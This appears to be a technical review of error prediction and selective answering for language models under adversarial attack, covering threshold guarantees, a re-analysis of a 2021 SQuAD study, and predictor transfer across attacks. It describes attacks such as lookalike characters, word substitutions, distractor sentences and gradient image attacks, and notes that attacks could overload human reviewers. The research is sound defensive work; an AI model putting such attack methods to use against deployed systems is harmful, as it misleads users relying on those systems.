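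A score that ranks answers well overall can still fail at strict thresholds. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that Qwen3-4B's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 on TriviaQA, but many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so even a very strict one accepts the errors among them.

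Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression to combine entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness. In most of their tests, this improved the risk-coverage curve and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. To measure the gap between the two rates, they set thresholds for target error rates between 5 and 30% and averaged how far the actual rates were from the targets. This average is more informative than AUROC for an operator who has promised a particular error rate.

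### One predictor on clean and attacked questions

Suppose a target model answers 1,000 clean questions and gets 180 wrong. The error predictor flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. It therefore catches a third of the errors and raises a false alarm on 40 of the 820 correct answers, or 4.9%.

An attack then raises the number of errors to 540. We assume the predictor still catches a third of them and flags 4.9% of the right answers.

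| | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 180 | 540 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Right answers flagged | 40 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 62% |
| Majority baseline | 82% | 54% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 89% |
| Answers kept | 900 | 798 |
| Risk among the answers kept | 13.3% | 45% |

On clean questions, the predictor's 84% accuracy is only two points above the majority baseline, but withholding the answers it flags still lowers the error rate from 18% to 13.3%. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports a larger benefit in a similar case, where removing the riskiest 20% of short pieces of generated text lowered the error rate, as judged by people, from 18.6% to 10.5%. By these figures, the removed fifth contained about 55% of the errors.

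Under attack, the predictor gains more over the majority baseline, more of its flags are correct, and its balanced accuracy is unchanged. Yet the error rate among the answers the system keeps more than triples. If *e* is the target model's error rate, *d* the share of errors the predictor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

risk among the answers kept = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

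The risk depends on *e*, which the attacker can change, so a threshold set on clean data doesn't guarantee the same risk under attack, even if the predictor detects errors as well as before. To bring the risk back to 13.3% with the same false-alarm rate, the predictor would have to catch about 88% of the errors. The example also assumes that *d* stays the same, but an attack that makes the target model more confident in its errors will probably lower *d*, which would raise the risk further.

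Operators can't measure the error rate without knowing the right answers, but they can count how many answers the predictor flags. Here the flagged share doubles from 10% to 20%, which would be a useful warning. But an attack that lowers *d* enough could keep that share steady while errors increase.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A simple way to set a threshold is to try several on a calibration set, a group of marked answers set aside for this purpose, and choose the one that keeps the most answers without exceeding the target error rate. The low error rate may partly reflect luck, since another sample of questions could have a higher one at the same threshold.

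Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, allow for this by using an upper bound on the error rate. For each candidate threshold, they count the answers it would keep, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *w*. They then calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound:

upper bound = the (1 − *δ*) quantile of the Beta(*w* + 1, *m* − *w*) distribution

If *δ* is 0.05, the true error rate at a threshold fixed in advance is no higher than this bound, with at least 95% confidence. In the clean example, 120 errors among 900 answers give an observed rate of 13.3% and a bound of about 15%. Wang and colleagues choose the most permissive threshold for which its own bound and the bounds of all stricter thresholds are within the target.

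COIN was tested on two question-answering datasets with five language models. With a target error rate of 15%, it kept 85% of Qwen-2.5-14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method. Average error rates stayed within the targets even when only a tenth of the data was available for calibration.

Other methods accept a weaker guarantee to answer more questions. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, score each kept answer. With a target error rate of 15%, a wrong answer adds 0.85 and a right one subtracts 0.15, so the total is zero or less exactly when the error rate is within the target. They choose the loosest threshold for which the average score plus a small safety margin is zero or less, both there and at every stricter threshold. On two datasets, the system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions,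 with average error rates of 14.3% and 13.8%. But the method guarantees the target only as the calibration set becomes very large.

These guarantees assume that calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they behave like random draws from the same source. The newer method in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also assumes exchangeable or independent, identically distributed data. An attack breaks this assumption because the attacker changes the later questions, often in ways chosen to cause errors. The guarantee still holds for questions like those used in calibration, but not for the altered questions the system now receives.

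Much milder changes can break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to limit the error rate to 10%, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions. When half the test questions were hard, the error rate among Qwen3-4B's kept answers exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. Without a deliberate change in the mix, it did so in 11% of trials, more than the 5% they had aimed for. Some of that excess may come from chance variation in the test sets.

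Asking the model to reason step by step did more damage. When Salem and colleagues made this change to the prompt but kept the old threshold, the error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold on answers to the new prompt cut the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect, so an operator can't easily guess which changes require a new threshold.

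Recalibration needs a fair number of marked answers. Even if a threshold keeps 25 answers and all are right, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 11.3%, so 25 answers are too few to show that the error rate is at most 10%. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new dataset and calibrated only on questions from that dataset, the model could answer none of the new questions with 25 marked answers, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500.

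Errors in the marks also matter. Flipping 5% of the calibration marks at random reduced the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. The actual error rate fell too, because the flips made the model look less accurate than it was. If markers tend to accept wrong answers, the model looks more accurate than it is, and the true error rate can exceed the target without anyone noticing.

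One defence is to calibrate on attacked questions. If a threshold meets the target on clean questions and on each known attack type, it also meets the target on any mixture of them, because the mixture's error rate is a weighted average of their error rates. Salem and colleagues got a similar benefit from setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. In the test with more hard questions, this reduced the share of trials over the target to zero for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. But a single threshold strict enough for the worst attack may withhold many good answers to clean questions. It also gives no protection against a new attack or a stronger version of a known one.

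Adding more varied calibration data does not reliably help. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets thresholds on either ordinary or pooled data and tests them on several kinds of changed input. With pooled data instead of ordinary data, the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded the 10% limit fell from six to three for Qwen3-4B but rose from four to five for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

### What to do with a flagged answer

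The system can abstain, ask a person or try again. Abstaining is the simplest, but it leaves the user without an answer, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a test that scores abstentions and wrong answers equally encourages models to guess. It compares training the model to abstain with leaving the model unchanged and using a separate selector to decide which answers to show. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions and made fewer errors than the original confidence filter, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on other datasets.

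Human reviewers can correct the answers the predictor flags but not the errors it misses. If reviewers corrected every flagged answer in the earlier example, 12% of all answers would still be wrong on clean questions and 36% under attack. The attack would also about double the number of answers to check, from 100 to 202 per thousand, so an attacker could overload the reviewers as well as cause errors.

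In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) studied how a system could retry questions it had abstained on. They either paraphrased the question ten times and combined the answers, or trained a second model to re-examine the target model's top ten answers. The system could still abstain if its new confidence was too low. They also considered showing a person two to five candidate answers and counted this as a success whenever the right answer was among them, which is optimistic because the person might choose a wrong one.

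They judged a second attempt by comparing its error rate with that of the original system at the same coverage. Otherwise, a method could appear useful only because it answered more questions, which the original system could also do with a lower threshold. At one threshold on SQuAD, the original system answered 56.2% of the questions with an error rate of 18.0%. Re-examining the top answers raised coverage to 63.7% and the error rate to 19.2%. The original system's error rate would have been 20.2% at that higher coverage, so re-examination lowered it by one percentage point. On TriviaQA, with the same threshold, the reduction was only 0.2 points.

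Varshney and Baral used a very small target model and did not test attacks. Re-examining the top answers might work well against distractors, because "John Elway" could easily be the runner-up to "Jeff Dean". Paraphrasing the question seems less promising because it leaves the false sentence in the passage. A second attempt after an attack probably needs to change the passage too, for example by removing the sentence that contains the first answer.

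## The 2021 SQuAD experiment, checked against its own numbers

The task of predicting a question-answering model's errors under attack comes from the 2021 study by Wu and colleagues. Their error predictor clearly beat the majority baseline in only one of six main comparisons. The published error counts suggest that this success came almost entirely from one feature, which identified which version of the target model produced each answer. An operator normally runs only one version, so this feature would be useless. Wu and colleagues reported the same predictor and scores in their 2020 preprint.

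### Two models and three perturbations

The target models were BERT and the BiDAF system with ELMo word vectors, called ELMo below. Wu and colleagues attacked the passages with the three perturbations described earlier: lookalikes for 25% of the characters, GloVe neighbours for 25% of the words, and machine paraphrases of sentences that did not contain the answer. All three left the answer span unchanged. Wu and colleagues chose 25% because Heigold and colleagues (2018), who tested noisy text on other language tasks, had found that performance levelled off at about that level. The lookalikes came from a public list of characters that, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2018), designers would probably draw identically within a matching set of typefaces. The consortium also publishes a larger table for detecting lookalikes, so an operator could find most of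 these characters before the passage reached the model.

Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 perturbed passages and judged that 65% of those with word substitutions and 83% of the paraphrased ones kept their meaning. Even if each percentage came from 100 passages, sampling error alone would be seven to nine points. The annotators could not tell the lookalike versions from the originals, and they noted that word substitution often made sentences ungrammatical. They did not separately check whether the altered passages still supported the right answer.

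An example from a side experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why that check matters. They found the five words in each passage that most affected the model's answer and made the paraphrasing system avoid them, which lowered F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions from 89.96 to 84.55. One question asked who led the Broncos with 105 receptions. The original sentence credited Demaryius Thomas with them, but the paraphrase left out the receptions. The model changed its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, which is wrong according to the original passage, but the paraphrased passage no longer contained the fact needed to answer the question.

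For each perturbation, Wu and colleagues trained the usual four versions of each target model, using clean data, half-perturbed data, fully perturbed data, and the clean and perturbed data combined. The last version had twice as much training data as the others. BERT started from a copy already trained on clean SQuAD text, so even its "fully perturbed" version had seen clean passages.

### Errors under each perturbation

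The table gives the number of wrong answers on perturbed SQuAD passages. Of the versions trained on clean text, ELMo made 3,732 errors on clean passages and BERT made 1,732.

| Training text | ELMo, lookalikes | ELMo, words | ELMo, paraphrase | BERT, lookalikes | BERT, words | BERT, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7,879 | 5,039 | 3,737 | 4,028 | 2,981 | 1,766 |
| Half perturbed | 3,115 | 4,855 | 3,706 | 1,931 | 2,858 | 1,951 |
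| Fully perturbed | 3,794 | 4,832 | 3,656 | 1,856 | 2,941 | 1,966 |
| Clean and perturbed | 2,911 | 4,730 | 3,723 | 2,176 | 2,876 | 1,951 |

The study's most secure finding is that lookalike characters more than doubled the errors of both models. Training on perturbed text removed most or all of the increase. Word substitutions initially added fewer errors, but training hardly reduced them. Some of the remaining errors may come from passages whose meaning had changed, which training could not fix.

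Ordinary paraphrasing added only five errors for ELMo and 34 for BERT, out of more than 10,000 questions. The paraphrase tests of the error predictor therefore mostly test whether it can predict errors the models make without an attack.

Wu and colleagues concluded that ELMo was more susceptible to attack than BERT. ELMo made more errors in every test, but it also made more on clean text. Lookalikes added far more errors for ELMo (4,147) than for BERT (2,296), while word substitutions added almost the same number for each (1,307 and 1,249).

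Two of the ELMo versions trained on lookalikes made fewer errors on attacked passages than the clean-trained version made on clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training helped the models handle unfamiliar words, but this would explain a return to normal performance better than an improvement on it. The attack left the answer span unchanged, which may have helped the models find it. If a quarter of all letters are lookalikes, a nine-letter phrase elsewhere in the passage has roughly a 92% chance of containing at least one, while "John Elway" contains none. A model trained on such passages could learn to look for clean words. Word substitution gives a weaker clue, since two neighbouring words both remain unchanged by chance 56% of the time. This would fit the smaller benefit of training on substituted words, but the study did not test this explanation.

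Wu and colleagues also tried combining the answers from the clean, half-perturbed and fully perturbed versions, keeping every word that appeared in at least two of the three. This gave little or no benefit on SQuAD, but on TriviaQA it cut BERT's errors under lookalikes to 3,935, from 5,880 with the best single version.

### The error predictor and its scores

The error predictor was a set of boosted decision trees, built with the XGBoost library at its default settings. Wu and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each pairing of target model and perturbation, using only SQuAD. They list seven features:

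- the training mix of the target model
- the perturbation type
- the question type, taken from its first word
- the length of the question
- the length of the passage
- the length of the model's answer
- the reading level of the passage

Each predictor was given only one type of perturbation, so perturbation type could not help it predict errors. The experiment therefore does not test whether knowing the attack helps.

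Wu and colleagues measured confidence for both models but did not include it in the list, so the study does not test confidence as a predictor either, though it might well have helped. *CrossCheck* (Arendt, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) describes the analysis tool that Wu and colleagues used, and shares two authors with the error predictor study. It reports that a BiDAF model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones for every type of SQuAD question, but not whether this remained true under attack.

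Wu and colleagues scored the predictors by micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts for both outcomes, "right" and "wrong". According to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the documentation of a machine-learning library, this measure equals accuracy when it includes every class. Weka's *Micro averages in multi-class classification* (2019) gives the reasoning for two classes. Every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. With *C* correct predictions and *M* mistakes:

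micro F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *M*) = *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The scores are therefore directly comparable with the majority baseline. The last column below is calculated from the error counts and does not appear in the paper.

| Target model and perturbation | Error predictor | Majority baseline | Baseline from error counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, lookalikes | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.581 |
| ELMo, words | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.540 |
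| ELMo, paraphrase | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.649 |
| BERT, lookalikes | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.764 |
| BERT, words | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.724 |
| BERT, paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.819 |

The calculation needs the number of test questions, which Wu and colleagues do not give. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set, which researchers usually use for testing. Four training mixes then give 4 × 10,570 = 42,280 answers for each predictor. For ELMo with lookalikes, the four error counts add up to 17,699, so 24,581 answers, or 58.1%, were right.

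All six recalculated baselines match the published ones after rounding. Other ways of assembling the data fit less well. Adding the combined model's answers as a fifth group would give baselines of 0.60 for ELMo with lookalikes and 0.81 for BERT with paraphrases. Using the 9,533 questions in SQuAD's separate test set would give 0.54 for ELMo with lookalikes. The predictors' data therefore almost certainly consisted of every development question four times, once for each version of the target model.

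With these more exact baselines, BERT's gains for lookalikes and words were each between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, depending on how the scores were rounded. ELMo's gain for words was between 1.5 and 2.5 points. For paraphrases, both predictors were within about half a point of the baseline and may have been slightly below it.

### One feature explains the largest gain

The 12-point gain for ELMo with lookalikes is much larger than the others. Judging by the error counts, a simple rule would produce it: predict "wrong" if the target model learned from clean text, and "right" otherwise. This calculation is also new.

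| Training text | Wrong answers | Right answers | Rule's prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7,879 | 2,691 | Wrong | 7,879 |
| Half perturbed | 3,115 | 7,455 | Right | 7,455 |
| Fully perturbed | 3,794 | 6,776 | Right | 6,776 |
| Clean and perturbed | 2,911 | 7,659 | Right | 7,659 |
| Total | 17,699 | 24,581 | | 29,769 |

The rule is correct for 29,769 of 42,280 answers, or 70.4%. The predictor, with all its features, had an accuracy of 0.70. Allowing for rounding, that is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the rule's accuracy.

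The trees probably learned something close to this rule, since Wu and colleagues report that clean training was a strong predictor of errors under lookalikes. Equal scores do not prove that the trees learned this exact rule, because they could have made different predictions and ended up with the same accuracy.

The rule works because the data mix four target models, one of which fails on 74.5% of the attacked questions. It predicts "wrong" for every answer from that model and "right" for every answer from the other three, so an operator who deploys any one of them can't use it to choose which answers to check. The 70.4% is the average of the four models' majority baselines, which are 74.5%, 70.5%, 64.1% and 72.5%. This average is a fair baseline for a predictor that knows the training mix, and against it the 12-point gain disappears.

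The rule gives no gain in the other five tests because, in each, all four versions of the target model answered more than half of the questions correctly. The best guess from the training mix alone is therefore always "right", which is also the majority baseline's guess. Any gains in these tests must come from other features or from flaws in the test.

### Four copies of every question

One such flaw is that the shuffled split can put copies of the same question in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Each question appears in four rows, so a test row has about a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of having at least one other copy of its question in the training data.

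The copies share the same question and presumably the same perturbed passage. Only the training mix, answer length and outcome can differ between them. Passage length, question length and reading level together nearly identify a question, so the trees could partly learn which questions the other versions of the model answered wrongly.

The low scores limit how much the leak can have mattered. In five of the six tests, the predictor gained no more than about 2.5 points even with the copies available. On new questions it would probably have done no better, and its gain of about two points for ELMo with word substitutions might have shrunk or vanished.

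A rerun with a grouped split would settle this, but it requires the individual predictions. Wu and colleagues wrote that they would release notebooks to reproduce their findings. Arendt and colleagues' public repository for the analysis tool lists two notebooks, one for the Iris flower measurements and one for newsgroup posts, and neither covers SQuAD.

### Question type, answer length and readability

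Before training the predictor, Wu and colleagues looked for features associated with errors. On SQuAD, "when" and "how" questions were among the easiest for the models under every perturbation. Most "how" questions asked "how many" or "how much", so both types usually called for a date or a number. Even wrong answers tended to be of the right kind, such as a date for a "when" question, which makes these errors hard to detect from the answer's form alone. The models made more errors on TriviaQA than on SQuAD, notably on "what", "which" and "who" questions.

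Longer answers were more often wrong on both datasets, and this trend was mostly consistent across the settings. Part of it may come from the marking, because a long answer has more words that can differ from the reference. Wu and colleagues do not define an error, but judging by the counts, they seem to have required an exact match. BERT's error rate on clean SQuAD was 16.4%, while F1 in the side experiment with paraphrases, presumably also with BERT, started at 89.96. With an average that high, at most about 10% of answers could have had no overlap with the reference, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably partly right.

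Errors had no visible relation to question length or passage length, and only a slight one to reading level. Wu and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. The median grade for SQuAD passages was 12.9 when the model was right and 13.0 when it was wrong. For TriviaQA, the medians were 17.1 and 17.5. Wu and colleagues concluded that harder passages cause more errors, but a difference of a tenth of a grade is too small to be useful for choosing which SQuAD answers to check.

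In the abstract of the 2021 version, Wu and colleagues call question type and answer length "the most predictive of model errors in adversarial setting". The preprint has the same scores, but its abstract does not include this claim. The evidence for answer length comes from the earlier analysis, where they plotted the ratio of right to wrong answers at each length. Answer length does not appear in their chart of the predictor's feature importance, whose ten labels cover eight question types and two kinds of training. When they discuss the chart, they name clean training as important for lookalikes, and question type for word substitutions and paraphrases.

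The support for question type is also limited. For paraphrases, neither predictor beat the baseline, so high importance there shows only that the trees used question type, not that it helped them predict errors. Importance also depends on the measure. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists several, including how often the trees split on a feature and how much each split improves the fit on average. Along any one path, a tree can split many times on a length but only once on whether a question begins with "when", so the first measure would tend to rank lengths higher, while the second could rank question types higher. Wu and colleagues do not specify which measure they used.

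Accuracy may understate how useful these features are, because a predictor beats the majority baseline only if it can find a group of answers that are wrong more than half the time. Under lookalikes, for example, the clean-trained version of BERT was wrong on 38.1% of the questions and the other three versions on 18.8% on average. Knowing the training mix doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy here, because even the worst version is usually right, but ranking the clean-trained version's answers as riskier gives an AUROC of 0.60. Answer length or question type could separate safer answers from riskier ones in the same way, and unlike the training mix, they vary between the answers of a single model. Wu and colleagues published no AUROC or risk-coverage curve, so their results don't show how well these two features would rank answers for checking.

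## Whether a predictor trained on one attack works on another

Wu and colleagues tested each of their error predictors on the perturbation it was trained on. Operators can't choose which attack they will face, so it is more useful to test a predictor on a held-out attack, a type missing from its training data. In such tests, predictors tend to keep much of their benefit when the new inputs cause errors in much the same way as the training inputs did, and to lose most or all of it when they don't.

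### Training only on clean errors

Training a predictor on clean errors takes the least work because developers don't have to make any attacks. Varshney and colleagues tested this with BERT models on 17 datasets covering question answering, detecting duplicate questions, and inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

Three of the alternatives compared with MaxProb were trained predictors. The first, a random forest, predicted whether an answer was right from text lengths and the model's probabilities. For natural language inference, it also used the model's chosen label. The second, also a random forest, used the same features to predict a score, which was 0.5 + MaxProb/2 for right answers and 0.5 − MaxProb/2 for wrong ones, so the most confident errors had the lowest scores. The third was a fine-tuned BERT model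 that took the text as input.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, and lower is better. The inference figures are averages over models trained on three different datasets.

| Confidence | Inference, clean | Inference, adversarial | Question answering, clean | Question answering, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 5.20 | 37.55 | 6.71 | 33.69 |
| Forest predicting right or wrong | 3.87 | 38.49 | 6.15 | 33.27 |
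| Forest predicting a score | 3.93 | 38.82 | 6.25 | 33.18 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 8.66 | 44.87 | 14.72 | 47.87 |

Both forests beat MaxProb on clean inputs but did worse on the adversarial inference datasets, where the forest predicting a score increased the area by 1.27 points. Varshney and colleagues conclude that no alternative matched MaxProb under attack, but their tables contain a few exceptions, including small gains for both forests in the last column. Those gains are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't identify the questions behind that column. The adversarial datasets it names are all for inference or duplicate detection, and it lists only ordinary datasets for question answering.

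One example shows how a rule that works on clean inputs can fail on adversarial ones. On DNLI, a set of inference problems based on dialogue, the model was right 94% of the time when it answered "follows", 91% when it answered "contradicts" and 76% when it answered "neutral". A forest that learned to treat "neutral" as a sign of error cut the area on clean inputs from 7.36 to 3.88. On the adversarial datasets, the same forest raised the area from 51.85 to 52.91, probably because "neutral" was no longer a good sign of error. Both areas are above 50, which means that with either method, more than half of the answers kept were wrong, averaged over all thresholds.

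### Adding errors from a second dataset

Kamath and colleagues trained their predictor on errors from a second source, hoping it would work better on a third. The target model was a BERT model trained on SQuAD. The predictor was a random forest with seven features: the passage length, the answer length and the top five probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset, such as TriviaQA, and tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a dataset it had not seen. The table averages the results over all 20 pairings of five datasets. Coverage is the largest share of questions the system could answer at the given accuracy.

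| Confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Both versions of the predictor had the same amount of training data. At 80% accuracy, training on SQuAD errors alone produced about 70% of the gain over MaxProb, and including the second dataset produced the rest. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding the second dataset to the target model's training. With MaxProb as the confidence score, this raised coverage only to 51.8%.

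The predictor helped largely because the test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from an unfamiliar dataset. A MaxProb of 0.6 meant about an 80% chance of a right answer on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets, so a single cut-off on MaxProb kept too many answers from the unfamiliar dataset. The predictor could partly correct for this by using passage length, which differs between datasets. Without that feature, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from the unfamiliar dataset, the predictor was hardly better than MaxProb.

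Training on one dataset improved results on another most when the two were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, for example, both use snippets from the web, and training on one improved results on the other. Training on other datasets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer.

Poor marking can make transfer look worse than it is. Kamath and colleagues trained the predictor on NewsQA, tested it on TriviaQA, and read 100 of the answers marked wrong despite receiving its highest confidence scores. They judged that 62 were valid alternatives or differed from the reference answer only in where the span began or ended.

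### From ordinary questions to distractors

A distractor adds only one sentence, so passage length barely helps distinguish attacked SQuAD questions from clean ones. Ye and Durrett tested whether their predictor transfers between questions altered by AddSent and two ordinary datasets. The table gives the area under the coverage-F1 curve (higher is better) for the predictor with LIME weights, the features that worked best when they trained and tested on the same dataset.

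| Trained on | Tested on AddSent | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MaxProb) | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| AddSent | 83.9 (same data) | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | 69.3 | 78.7 (same data) | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | 68.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 (same data) |

A simple ratio measures how much of a predictor's benefit survives the move to new data:

share of gain kept = (area when trained elsewhere − MaxProb area) / (area when trained on the same data − MaxProb area)

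A predictor trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA kept 52% of the gain over MaxProb that a predictor trained on HotpotQA achieved, calculated as (77.0 − 75.7) / (78.2 − 75.7). From HotpotQA to TriviaQA, the figure was 60%. From TriviaQA to AddSent, it was −12%, so an operator facing distractors would have done better with MaxProb. Every predictor transferred to or from AddSent did worse than MaxProb.

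Features that work very well against one attack can make a predictor worse than a simpler one on other data. When Ye and Durrett trained predictors on AddSent and tested them on HotpotQA, the LIME predictor had an area under the curve of 71.4, compared with 75.1 for a predictor that used only lengths and the top five probabilities. The LIME predictor had learned to rely on the proper nouns in the question, but HotpotQA's questions are hard for other reasons.

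The predictors seemed to transfer much better in another experiment, in which Ye and Durrett mixed clean SQuAD questions into both the training and test data. On a mixture of clean and AddSent questions, MaxProb had an area of 85.0. The LIME predictor had an area of 90.9 when trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA, 91.7 when trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA, and 94.5 when trained on SQuAD and AddSent. The two predictors trained without AddSent therefore kept 62% and 71% of the gain over MaxProb that came from training with it.

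The clean questions could explain much of this difference. RoBERTa's F1 was 92.2 on clean SQuAD questions and 68.0 on AddSent questions. In a mixture with equal numbers of each, as in the study by Kamath and colleagues, a predictor that ranked every clean question above every attacked one, and ranked at random within each group, would have an area of about 88.5. With a moderately good ranking of the clean questions, it could reach 90.9 while still ranking the attacked questions at random. The mixed test is realistic for a system that receives both kinds of question, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a predictor can identify which answers to trust under attack.

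### From one image attack to others

The most complete test of transfer between attacks comes from image recognition. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained a second neural network, the "mentor," to predict whether an image classifier would label an image correctly. The mentor's only input is the image. They also trained it to reproduce the classifier's score for each label, which gives it more information than just whether the classifier was right.

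Han and Zhang trained their final error predictor, or mentor, on a single attack, PIFGSM, which adds patches of faint noise. They tested it on three other attacks. PGD repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Jitter works similarly but adds random noise to the classifier's scores to make the resulting errors more varied. CW searches for the smallest change that causes an error. They also tested the mentor on clean images and on four kinds of ordinary distortion. They split the data by original image, so no version of a test image appeared in training.

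The table gives balanced accuracy for predicting the errors of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Guessing scores 50%. The middle column shows the rival method that did best on average, a neural network trained on clean errors with a different loss function.

| Test images | Mentor trained on PIFGSM | Network trained on clean errors | MaxProb, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.3 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
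| Speckle noise | 69.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Blur | 65.6 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Spatter | 71.1 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Colour saturation | 69.9 | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| PIFGSM | 75.4 | 67.9 | 53.6 |
| PGD | 73.1 | 64.7 | 50.3 |
| Jitter | 70.3 | 63.2 | 50.4 |
| CW | 67.4 | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Average | 70.4 | 66.7 | 65.1 |

The mentor transferred well to PGD and Jitter, where MaxProb was no better than guessing. Changing MaxProb's cut-off did not help. But MaxProb did better than the mentor on clean images, on all four ordinary distortions and on CW. Operators who expect mostly clean images might therefore prefer MaxProb, even though the mentor has the higher average. An error predictor that used both the image and MaxProb might do better than either, since they fail on different inputs.

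The average also includes the attack the mentor trained on. Without PIFGSM, the mentor averages 69.7% and MaxProb 66.7%, so the mentor's lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.0. (These averages give clean images less weight, because Han and Zhang tested each distortion and attack at three strengths.)

The comparison with the network trained on clean errors changes the design as well as the training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Han and Zhang trained mentors of the same design on clean, distorted or attacked images. The mentors trained on attacked images had the highest average accuracy on all three image datasets. Han and Zhang attribute this to small attacks placing images close to the boundary between a right and a wrong label, where a predictor can learn most about the classifier.

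Training on a stronger attack made the mentor much worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a mentor trained on PIFGSM averaged 74.3% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. When the limit was 8/255, the average fell to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Strong attacks push images far from the decision boundary and leave the mentor fewer right answers to learn from. For question answering, this suggests that training data should include weak attacks that sometimes fail.

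Training on more attacks helped only modestly. A CIFAR-10 mentor trained on all nine conditions averaged 78.4%, compared with 74.3% for the mentor trained on weak PIFGSM alone. Guessing would score 50%, so training on that one attack gave 86% of the improvement over guessing that training on all nine conditions gave. Mentors also worked about as well on a classifier of a different design as on the one they had trained on, so they probably learned, in part, which images are hard for classifiers in general.

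Image attacks may be an unusually favourable case for transferring a predictor from one attack to another. PIFGSM, PGD and Jitter all make small pixel changes guided by the classifier's gradients, so they probably exploit similar weaknesses. Text attacks can have much less in common. Putting a Cyrillic letter in a word makes it unreadable to the model, while a distractor is readable but contains a false answer.

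### Held-out rewrites for language models

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested held-out rewrites on two language models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with six published rewrites. Three restructure sentences, one adds irrelevant statements, and two come from collections called "checklist" and "stress".

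Their error predictor is a logistic regression with three features:

- Margin is the score of the right option minus the score of the best wrong option when the model reads the clean question. A large margin means that the answer is harder to change.
- Displacement is how far the rewrite moves the model's hidden state at a chosen layer.
- Gain is how much this movement grows or shrinks by a later layer.

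In symbols, let *z* be the model's scores for the options before softmax, *h* the hidden state for the clean question and *h*′ the hidden state for the rewrite. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, at an earlier layer *a* and a later layer *b*. Then:

margin = *z*(right option) − *z*(best wrong option)

displacement = ‖*h*′ₐ − *h*ₐ‖

gain = ‖*h*′_b − *h*_b‖ / (displacement + *ε*)

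The bars mean the length of the difference between two states, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For Qwen, the layers are 52 and 54 out of 64. If a rewrite moves the state by 10 units at layer 52 and 15 units at layer 54, the gain is about 1.5. The fitted predictor predicts a higher risk of error when the margin is small and when the displacement or gain is large.

For each model, Hu and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly before they were rewritten, and counted a rewrite as a failure if it made the model's answer wrong. For each test, they removed one type of rewrite from the training data, along with every version of the test questions. The predictor was therefore tested on a new type of rewrite and new questions at the same time.

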